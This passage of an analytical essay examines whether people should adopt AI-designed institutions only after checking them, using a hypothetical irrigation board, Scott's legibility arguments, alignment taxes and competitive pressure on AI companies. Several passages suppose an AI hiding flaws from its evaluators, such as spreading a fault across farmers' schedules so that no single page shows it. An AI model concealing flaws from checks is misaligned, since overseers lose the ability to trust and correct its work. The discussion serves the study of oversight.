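*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the design of institutions. Each participant uses AI in three different ways to write a policy on AI safety. In one, a single AI system interviews the participant and writes the policy alone. In another, the participant discusses the policy with several AI agents. The experiment compares ways of writing a policy, so it can't show whether people reject policies that would have worked well.

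There seems to be no 2026 study that tested AI-designed institutions after people had rejected them. The closest evidence is still the sharing game of Koster and colleagues, in which most players preferred an AI's rule to familiar ones such as equal shares. But they voted after playing ten rounds under each rule, and they might have voted differently if they had only read a description.

The water board could measure its false rejections by trying some of the designs it turns down. Suppose it picks 20 rejected designs at random and tries each on a few farms, and none does better than the rota. It could then be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of its rejected designs were better. This would only work for designs that are safe to try on a small scale and show their value within a few seasons.

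## Whether checking is what removes local knowledge

Evaluators can reject good designs without destroying anyone's local knowledge. Critics who draw on Scott make the stronger claim that insisting on checks drives such knowledge out, as happened in the spruce forests and the planned villages. But Scott blames the disasters he describes on four conditions occurring together, not on checking, and a rule about checking AI designs creates few of those conditions.

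### Four conditions for a disaster

In Alexander's summary, Scott thinks a disaster like Soviet collective farming or forced resettlement in Tanzania requires four conditions. The government must have reasons to make its land and people easier to see and count, its planners must hold high-modernist beliefs, and the state must be authoritarian. Civil society, meaning the groups and local bodies through which people could resist, must also be too weak to do so, as in Russia after the revolution or in colonies after Europeans took over.

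A checking rule works against high-modernist belief. Planners who are certain that science supports their plans see little need for a check, whereas a water board that requires one admits that it might be wrong. The board could still become overconfident once a spreadsheet has confirmed that no schedule beats Design B, because some members may forget that the proof depends on the crop figures in their table.

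Requiring checkable designs doesn't make a state authoritarian, although a dictator could apply the rule as strictly as an elected board could. The rule doesn't weaken civil society either, but dropping it might, because farmers can't easily argue with a schedule that nobody in the valley can explain or test.

The rule can, however, add to the pressure to collect information about the valley centrally. The board needs a crop figure for every field to confirm Design B's certificate, and it needs harvest records and probably meters to test the design. It can therefore go beyond simple designs only by collecting more information about the farms, though running Design B would require much of it anyway.

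If Scott is right that a disaster needs all four conditions, an elected board with a checking rule is unlikely to repeat what happened in Tanzania. The critics can reply that they fear a milder harm. A democratic council might lose a little local knowledge with each standard plan it approves, without ever causing a famine. Scott's four conditions are meant to explain catastrophes, so their absence doesn't rule out this slow loss.

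### How much Scott concedes

Alexander thinks Scott concedes so much that little of his case seems to remain. Scott admits that life expectancy in the old unplanned cities was in the forties, because people lived packed together without sewers, light or fresh air. He also admits that farm productivity has risen enormously, and that the Green Revolution, which spread high-yield crops to poorer countries, saved millions of lives.

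Scott says he objects to legibility only when it is combined with the other three conditions. First Things' *Legibility* quotes him on the premodern state, which knew so little about its subjects that its interventions were "often crude and self-defeating". Alexander finds Scott's position unsatisfying because it seems to leave only lessons that few people would dispute, such as that authoritarianism is bad.

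Alexander suggests that the speed of change may matter more. Western farmers adopted scientific methods gradually and saw how each one worked, while Tanzania got the whole system at once. He also thinks Scott may believe that argument between government and civil society lets people adopt scientific advances smoothly. On both accounts, people are safer when they can find out how a change is working and respond, and checking a design by its results helps them do that.

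He also asks when to trust local knowledge. Scott reports that Tanzanian farmers using traditional methods at least sometimes grew more per acre than European colonists using scientific ones. But parents who refuse vaccines because they fear autism also trust their own judgement over that of experts, and they are wrong. We can't distinguish these cases by respecting local knowledge in general. We can settle them without favouring experts or local people in advance, by comparing harvests in the first case and vaccinated with unvaccinated children in the second.

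Experts can sometimes get local knowledge just by asking for it. Alexander describes doctors who refuse to keep prescribing important drugs to psychiatric patients unless the patients give up marijuana. The doctors are then surprised when the patients deteriorate without it, although the patients had repeatedly warned them.

### Plans that were easy to read and seldom tested

Scott's failed schemes would have passed a check that consisted of reading the plan, because a minister could immediately understand a plan for villages in straight rows. Alexander says most high modernists knew little of the relevant mathematics or science and were content to put things in evenly spaced grids. The planners seldom compared results from small trials before imposing a scheme on everyone. Tanzania moved five million people in about three years, which left little time to learn from the first villages.

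A modest trial might have been enough. Suppose the government had moved 20 villages, left 20 similar ones alone, and compared their harvests after a year. Suppose also that harvests normally vary between villages with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and that moving cut them by 25%. The uncertainty in the comparison would be

20% × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3%,

so the loss would be about four times the uncertainty. Officials could have argued that the first year was unusually disruptive, but a second harvest would have tested that too.

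The government would also have had to act on the result, and an evaluator who wants control may approve a plan that provides it even if the harvest suffers. A trial would not have saved the spruce forests either, because the first planting did well.

Scott's cases are therefore good evidence against approving designs only by reading them, but much weaker evidence against testing their results, because a test might have shown that the farmers' own methods were better. The critics' worry remains strongest for designs that take decades to test, because evaluators may have to rely on reading them.

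### How more legible states have performed

Evidence from comparing countries suggests that legibility doesn't usually do harm. Political scientists have tested something close to the claim that countries are worse places to live when their governments can see more of what happens in them, and mostly found the opposite.

In *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013), Lee and Zhang measure the state's presence in people's lives by how accurately people report their ages in a census. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so too many of the recorded ages end in 0 or 5. States give people reasons to know their age by using it to decide who can vote, marry or draw a pension. They also issue birth certificates and teach arithmetic in schools.

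The Myers Index measures how unevenly people report the final digits of their ages. It is half the sum of the gaps between each digit's share and 10%, after a correction for there being fewer people at older ages. If 20% of ages end in 0, 16% end in 5 and each of the other eight digits has 8%, the index is

½ × (10 + 6 + 8 × 2) = 16.

This means 16% of people would have to give a different final digit to make the shares equal. The index runs from 0 to 90.

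In a 2017 article, Lee and Zhang applied the index to 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012. Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the article, reports that provinces with more accurate ages collected more income tax, based on a comparison across 12 countries. Across up to 111 countries, more accurate ages went with lower infant mortality and higher literacy and school enrolment. For Kenya in the 2000s, an improvement of one standard deviation corresponds to about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

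Lee and Zhang caution that these results don't establish cause. The link with literacy is particularly hard to interpret, because people who have been to school are more likely to know their age. A country with good schools would therefore look more legible even if its government did nothing useful with the census.

*State First, Then Democracy* (D'Arcy and Nistotskaya, 2015) uses land records instead. A cadastre is a survey-based register of plots of land and their owners. A country gets between 0.25 and 1 point for each year it had a cadastre before becoming a democracy, with more for maps and for covering at least three-quarters of the country. Sweden scores 335, from 98 years of written records at half a point each and 286 years of mapped records at one point each. But under the paper's own scale, the written records should get only a quarter of a point a year, which would make the total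 about 311.

They then compare democracies that have similar economies, are similarly democratic, and have been democracies for a similar length of time. A score one standard deviation higher is associated with about 13% lower infant mortality and about 11 more points on an international test of 15-year-olds. Their explanation is that everyone benefits from roads and clinics but would prefer others to pay for them. People in a small group can see who isn't contributing, but the state in a country of millions needs records to find out.

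D'Arcy and Nistotskaya's results are more reassuring than their argument. They think states had to override their citizens' wishes to build these records, and that this is harder once citizens can vote. Early record-keeping may therefore have combined two of Scott's conditions, a drive for legibility and an authoritarian state. The study also covers only countries that later became democracies, so it leaves out states that kept good records and remained authoritarian, where Scott would most expect disasters.

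D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson (2021) studied a broader sample of 159 countries over the last thousand years and found that countries had higher incomes per person after introducing cadastres. In a later research brief, D'Arcy and colleagues call the evidence of a causal effect suggestive but not definitive, because governments may introduce cadastres when the economy is already recovering from a crisis.

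Better records don't always have much effect either. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the land survey that France began under Napoleon and argues that the effects of such surveys may stay local when politics is unstable. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips compared several government records of the same schools and clinics and found that little changed when a school or clinic became more legible.

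The main limit of all these studies is that they measure how much a government knows, while Scott objects to rebuilding places to match what it knows. A government can record awkwardly shaped fields in a land register without straightening them. So the studies are evidence against a general fear of legibility, but they can't show whether rearranging the fields would have been harmless.

### What people lose by being seen or unseen

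People the state knows little about may also miss out on its help. Broadstreet's *Count me if you can* uses the 1897 census to calculate the Myers Index, which measures how inaccurately people report their ages, for districts of European Russia. The index averages about 15 but ranges from 4 to 27 across districts. Age reporting was less accurate in districts with many religious minorities, even though the minorities were more literate than the Orthodox. The state had long governed these minorities through their own leaders, and many Muslim communities resisted the census out of distrust.

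During the Russian famine of 1891–92, districts with less accurate age data and more minorities received considerably less state relief. The state's limited knowledge of these communities may have protected them from interference in good years, but it hurt them when the harvest failed. The figures don't show how much of the gap was due to poor information and how much to officials' hostility to minorities, though officials thought better population data would have helped them target relief.

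People may choose to become more visible if they gain from it. *Going the Last Mile* (Harbers and Hunter, 2025) studies elderly people in the Global South, many of them poor, indigenous or rural, who had lived for decades without official proof of age. Pensions gave them a reason to register their births. Similarly, the water board could offer farmers a better schedule in return for describing their soil, instead of sending inspectors.

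Some evidence supports Scott's fear about local knowledge. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, explains that rulers who know little about a region often leave powerful local people to govern it. Better information lets rulers monitor these intermediaries and makes it more attractive to replace them with agents of the state. The local elites probably knew things that an official from the capital didn't, though they weren't necessarily good rulers.

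In this account, the centre can manage without local people once it has enough information. If the valley's board had a complete register of fields and an AI to read it, the board might likewise decide that it no longer needed to consult the farmers along each canal. That risk comes from how the board uses its register, and it would exist even if the board never checked Design B.

Replacing local people can also make the state worse at its own tasks. VoxDev's *Tax capacity* reports that in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, city chiefs collected taxes more successfully than state agents because the chiefs knew more about potential taxpayers. A government that compared the two groups' results would have had a reason to keep the chiefs.

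### Whether AI can take in local detail

The foresters Scott describes reduced a forest to a few sizes of tree partly because a person working from a table could handle only limited detail. An AI doesn't face the same limit, so it could use a different crop figure for every field, read hundreds of pages of farmers' notes, and revise the schedule when someone reported a broken pump. If high modernism failed because ministries had to simplify, an AI planner might avoid that failure.

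*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a 2024 essay co-written by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, rejects this hope. It argues that software also sorts a messy world into categories and then acts on them. For example, agricultural technology companies turn farms into data and use it to decide where to apply water and fertiliser. The essay argues that more data and better algorithms won't help, because the problem is relying on rigid systems at all. Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade similarly argue in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) that algorithms impose their own categories.

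Facebook's advertising categories show how wrong such sorting can be. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about the interests Facebook had assigned to its users. In the survey, 13% of users thought their categories described them very accurately, 46% somewhat accurately, 27% felt misrepresented, and 11% had no categories. Rinehart, who is white, found that Facebook had put him in a category called "African-American multicultural affinity".

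An advertiser can make money even if a quarter of its audience is in the wrong category, but a farmer may lose a crop if the AI has recorded her clay as sand. However, the survey is seven years old, and a newer AI could work from a farmer's own description of her land instead of assigning it to a fixed category. The board could test whether it would then make fewer mistakes.

People also change what they do once a system starts sorting them. Schneier's essay mentions restaurants that have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to appear in searches, and delivery drivers who hung phones in trees to trick Amazon's system. If the AI gave more water to farms with sandy soil, some farmers would report that their soil was sandier than it was. Some of the board's information would therefore be false, even though it would be more detailed than any ministry ever had.

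Scott's officials simplified the forest so that they could understand it. Another of the essay's points is that an AI may make the valley legible only to itself and leave the board as ignorant as before. The design could then contain local knowledge without the board being able to tell, and the board would have to find out from the harvest or from the farmers.

The essay gives many examples but doesn't measure how often data-driven systems fail, and it accepts that modern institutions were largely an improvement on what came before. Its strongest evidence against relying on records comes from ordinary workplaces. Employees who follow every rule to the letter, as in a work-to-rule strike, can bring a company almost to a halt, because the written rules leave out much of what they normally do. An AI that learned from the company's rules and records would miss the same things. It could learn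 some of them by interviewing the staff, but only what they could put into words.

The board could test the two views by letting the AI schedule some canals and the farmers schedule others. If the AI's canals did no better, the farmers probably knew something useful that the AI's records had missed. If the AI's canals did much better for several years, the farmers' knowledge would matter less for sharing out water, though it might still matter for everything else on the farm.

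### Letting farmers check their own fields

So far the board has done all the checking, but farmers could do some of it. Design B has 12,000 settings, an average of 30 per farm, and the season lasts 30 weeks. The AI could therefore give each farmer a page with about one line per week, showing when her gates will open and how much water her crops will get. Nobody in the capital can read the whole design, but a farmer could read her own page and notice if the AI had mistaken her clay for sand.

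This could catch errors that sampling would miss. Suppose one setting would drown the seedlings on a single farm. The jury that sampled 300 settings had only a 2.5% chance of seeing it. If farmers notice four out of five such errors on their own pages, the chance of catching it is 80%. The evidence from the chiefs in Kananga suggests that local people often know more than officials, although collecting a tax is a different task from judging a plan.

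Each farmer also has a reason to ask for more water than she needs. The board could reduce this problem by asking for facts that neighbours can confirm, such as whether a field is clay, instead of asking whether she is satisfied. Each of the twelve canals has about 33 farms, few enough for people to know one another's land. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya's point about small groups applies here, because neighbours can see who is cheating. But if everyone on a canal would gain from the same exaggeration, they might all confirm it.

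Farmers' objections also have to affect what is done. The Tanzanian government moved farmers regardless of what they knew about their soil. In the valley, a farmer could find an error in her new schedule and still lose her crop if the board ignored her. To prevent this, the board could agree not to run the schedule until it has answered her objection, or it could let her keep her turn under the rota.

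Even with this protection, farmers who each check their own page miss faults that arise only when the farms' schedules are combined. If the schedule opens 33 gates on one canal in the same hour, every page may look sensible and the last farm may still get no water. An AI could hide a flaw this way. The board can catch this particular fault by adding up the flows, but that is a central check, which it would still need.

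Someone would also need to compare the pages. A hill farmer might accept a little less water than she had hoped, without knowing that every other hill farmer had received less too. And if the schedule used up the groundwater, no page would show it, because each farm's share of the drop in the water table would be tiny.

People without fields would have no page to check. Farm labourers might lose work if the schedule favoured crops that need fewer workers, and a village downstream might depend on water that seeps from the valley's canals.

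## When the cost becomes a competitive disadvantage

If the water board takes time to check Design B, a neighbouring valley may adopt the same design unchecked and sell its extra crops first. But checking can leave even a board with no rivals worse off, so it helps to work out the value of a check without competition before considering the neighbour.

### When a check pays without rivals

Suppose the board measures everything against Design A, the rota, which it knows to be safe. Compared with the rota, Design B gains the valley *g* if it is sound and loses *l* if it is flawed, and the chance of a flaw is *p*. On average, adopting it unchecked is worth

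(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

A check costs *c*. It exposes a flawed design with probability *d* and wrongly rejects a sound one with probability *f*. If the board rejects Design B, it keeps the rota and gains nothing. Checking first is therefore worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*g* − *p*(1 − *d*)*l* − *c*,

which beats adopting Design B unchecked if

*pdl* > (1 − *p*)*fg* + *c*.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. The right side is the average gain lost when the check rejects sound designs, plus the cost of the check.

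For example, suppose *g* is 12% of one year's harvest, *l* is 60% and *c* is 1%, one design in ten is flawed, and the check exposes 80% of flaws. Adopting Design B unchecked is then worth 4.8% of a harvest. Checking it first is worth 7.5% if the check rejects a tenth of sound designs, but only 3.2% if it rejects half of them. Checking becomes worse than not checking once the check rejects more than about 35% of sound designs. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for the design of institutions, so a real board would have to estimate it.

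The result also depends on how much the board trusts the AI. If the check rejects a tenth of sound designs, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a flaw is above about 4.5%. If the chance is 30%, Design B is worth about 3 with the check and −9.6 without it. A board that couldn't check would therefore keep the rota, so the valley doesn't lose any designs because of the check.

An AI that hides its flaws makes the check less useful when the board needs it most. If the chance of a flaw is 30% and the check exposes only 30% of flaws, checking is worth about −6, and the board should keep the rota whatever the check finds.

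### Losses that stay the same and losses that grow

Suppose the neighbouring valley adopts Design B in the spring, while the board spends two seasons testing it. If the design is sound, the neighbour earns more for two years. Then the board adopts it too, and the two valleys produce equally well. The board has suffered a one-off loss from which it can recover.

A company that improves its product in rounds, each building on the one before, can lose much more. Suppose each round improves the product by 10%, and checking forfeits a quarter of that, leaving 7.5%. After one round, an unchecked rival is about 2% ahead, which customers might not notice. After 20 rounds, the ratio between the two products is

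(1.10/1.075)²⁰ ≈ 1.58,

so the rival is about 58% ahead. The company that checks would need another six rounds or so to reach the same point.

Checking delays a company by a fixed amount if it starts each new round while still checking the last one. If it waits for the checking to finish, the delay grows with each round. For example, if each round takes four months and checking takes another month, the company completes 16 rounds while its rival completes 20, and the rival ends up 46% ahead. Overlapping the work avoids most of this loss, though the company may have to redo a round that it built on a flawed one.

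The one-off picture suits a design that people adopt once and that doesn't help them find the next one, such as a bridge or a pension system. The compounding picture suits work in which each round's product or profits help make the next. AI development is the clearest case, because AI systems now help build their successors. Compounding also needs room for improvement. The certificate for Design B shows that no schedule can beat it, given the table of crops, so a neighbour who adopts it first can pull further ahead only by investing its extra income in something other than the schedule, such as better canals.

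The figure of 58% also assumes that none of the rival's unchecked rounds fails. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing and making the product 40% worse. The rival then improves by 7.5% a round on average, the same as the company that checks, even if checking prevents every failure. But the rival still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 rounds without a failure and finishing 58% ahead, while a single failure leaves it about 14% behind. If there are five such rivals and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one has no failures is 89%. The market leader would then probably be a company that skipped its checks and was lucky, and others might copy it.

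### Alignment taxes and safety taxes

AI safety researchers often call the extra burden of making an AI system safe or well-behaved a tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance, the work and money that go into alignment, and the delay before a company can release a model. A water board that insists on checkable designs could face all three, through a smaller harvest, spending on soil surveys and proof tools, and a wait for trial results.

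Leike suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computing a model needs to make up for it. If the safer model always has to write two answers and submit the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers for one task in ten and one answer for each of the others, he puts the tax at 40%. A reader of Leike's post pointed out that it is 30%, because the model would have written one answer for each task anyway.

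In a competitive market, Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. But much larger taxes may be affordable where nobody is competing for customers. His example is using AI to do the alignment research for a new model. If that research would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. This works only if the new model isn't taxed much more heavily than the last one, since otherwise the taxes compound with each generation.

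Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, defines the safety tax as the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capabilities, and considers how it might change as a technology becomes more powerful. Some problems have a lasting solution that costs little to apply, as fire-resistant materials do for buildings. Others, such as computer security, need new work whenever the technology changes. He expects the tax to rise to a peak and later settle at a constant level. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts.

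Specialists only have to build a proof checker once, and anyone can then use it with little effort, but every new institution needs its own specification. The burden of checking would probably be greatest when AI systems had started to produce designs too complicated for the existing checks and nobody had yet built better ones, and rivals who didn't check would gain the most ground then.

Thoroughly checking only the most dangerous parts of a design can lower the tax. Gooen (2026), in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, points out that making 0.1% of an AI's actions a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. The board could spend most of its budget on the few gates that can flood a canal and check a sample of the rest. But it would have to know which gates those were, so Wentworth's objection about not knowing what to look for applies here too.

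### When reviewing becomes the bottleneck

As AI makes designing faster, skipping checks saves a larger share of a project's time. Suppose a project used to take 80 days to design and 20 to check, so skipping the check saved 20% of the time. If AI makes designing ten times as fast, the project takes 8 days to design and still 20 to check, so skipping the check saves 71%. A rival who doesn't check could once finish 1.25 times as many projects as someone who does, and can now finish 3.5 times as many.

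*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company accepts them. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

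The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of company-wide changes. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46.

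The number of people reviewing code did not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by relying on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
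| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment throughout the period. Reviews with comments did not get faster. The slowest tenth of changes that received comments took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the increase.

This is evidence that an organisation under pressure to produce more will check less closely by hand, but not that the organisation suffered as a result. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair, once He and colleagues adjusted for how busy the developers were. Automated review may have been an adequate substitute. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

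The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools. Developers also chose when to start using them, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that could be due to chance. The pressure came from the company's own target rather than from a rival. That target counted changes, so it captured the gain in output but not the decline in how carefully people reviewed them.

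Scientific publishing may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle, and expects AI systems to eventually write and review the papers.

### How AI companies have responded to competition

AI companies have already changed their safety policies because of what rivals might do. The changes concern safety measures in general, such as protecting a model from theft or misuse, rather than whether people can check an AI's designs, but they are useful evidence of how firms behave when caution could make them fall behind.

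Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the difficulty a "collective action problem" because if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

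Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are weaker. It makes no such commitment if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a delay would put it at the greatest competitive disadvantage. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the latest version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

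Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It had so far managed to provide the protections its models needed, but thought a single company might find stronger protections impossible. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's tax, which is bearable now but may become much higher. The policy says that Anthropic has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which one company pauses while careless rivals move ahead. The change is therefore evidence of the harm a company expected from competition, not of harm it had already suffered.

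In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down together (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and wants their governments to seek a wider international agreement.

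Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, but thought companies were more likely to hold back new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Companies were therefore more willing to accept inspection, which puts them at little disadvantage if rivals accept it too, than to commit to a slower pace.

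A joint slowdown would also tend to keep the leader ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He argues that regulation shapes which uses of a technology the market rewards, so the incentives that drive the race can change.

### When customers and insurers reward checking

Skipping checks is an advantage partly because a company doesn't pay for failures until they happen, and insurance can change that. In the example of a product that improves by 10% a round, each unchecked round had a 5% chance of making the product 40% worse instead of better. An insurer that charged the average cost of such failures would take 2.5 percentage points from every round, leaving 7.5%. The rival that skips checks would then grow exactly as fast as the company that checks, and a lucky run would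 no longer put it ahead.

An insurer could also reward the board for checking by charging a lower premium. With the figures used earlier, it would charge 6% of a year's harvest to cover an unchecked Design B. After a check that rejects a tenth of sound designs, about 2.4% of the designs that pass are flawed, so the premium would fall to about 1.4% of the harvest.

Liability matters most when the harm falls on other people. Suppose a flawed Design B would cost 60, with 40 falling on a village downstream. If the board counted only its own loss of 20, the check would no longer seem worth its cost, although it prevents more harm than it causes overall. If the law made the board compensate the village, the board would again have a reason to check. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes using the tax system in a similar way, with credits for consumers who choose safe AI and penalties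 for companies that don't comply.

These incentives work only if someone can estimate the risk. An insurer has no record of past failures for a new kind of design, so it may have to check the design itself or refuse to cover it. Neither an insurer nor a company that a court holds liable can pay for a loss larger than its funds. If Design B slowly ruined the groundwater, the board members who had adopted it might have retired before anyone could sue.

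Customers sometimes prefer the safer product even when no law requires it. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to similarly sized models without that training. In one comparison, people preferred a version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so in that respect the training had a negative tax. But customers could see the benefit of that training in almost every answer, whereas in most years they would see no benefit from a check that prevents a rare disaster. When OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter limits than competing products had, those products gained more users, though Leike cautions that they also differed in other ways.

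A certificate may help here, because a buyer can confirm it before anything goes wrong. Farmers choosing between two irrigation schedules could run the checker on both and pay more for the one with a proof that the canals won't overflow. A seller who had skipped the work couldn't offer that proof.

### What common rules would change

Suppose the neighbouring valley faces the same choice as the board. As before, checking is worth 7.5 to each valley and not checking is worth 4.8. Suppose also that if only one valley checks, it loses sales worth 4 to the other, which reaches the market first. The table gives the board's result first, then the neighbour's.

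| | Neighbour checks | Neighbour doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Board checks | 7.5 and 7.5 | 3.5 and 8.8 |
| Board doesn't check | 8.8 and 3.5 | 4.8 and 4.8 |

The board and its neighbour each earn more by not checking, whatever the other does. So both skip the check and get 4.8, although each would get 7.5 if both checked. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a more general model of this problem, in which AI developers divide their spending between safety, which affects the chance of a disaster, and performance, which affects how well they compete.

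A rule that made both valleys check would leave each 2.7 better off, but only because the check itself is worth having. If the check rejected half of all sound designs, it would be worth 3.2 to each valley, and the same rule would leave both worse off than if neither checked. A common rule keeps a careful evaluator from falling behind careless rivals, but it doesn't recover the good designs that a poor check rejects.

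They also don't bind rivals outside the agreement. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei says that even among American companies, some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation.

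Someone also has to find out whether rivals are really checking, which is one purpose of the embedded evaluators. An inspector could easily use records to enforce a rule that a person must approve every design. But reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied approved about half of all changes without comment, and an inspector couldn't tell from the record whether the reviewers had read those changes carefully. The inspector would learn more by planting known flaws, as the board could do to test its AI checkers.

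The rule's wording would also matter, because a bad rule would apply everywhere. If the law allowed valleys to adopt only plans their boards could read, no valley would lose customers to a less careful neighbour, but none could use Design B. If it required a check that caught, say, 80% of planted flaws, each board could choose between proofs, trials and asking the farmers.
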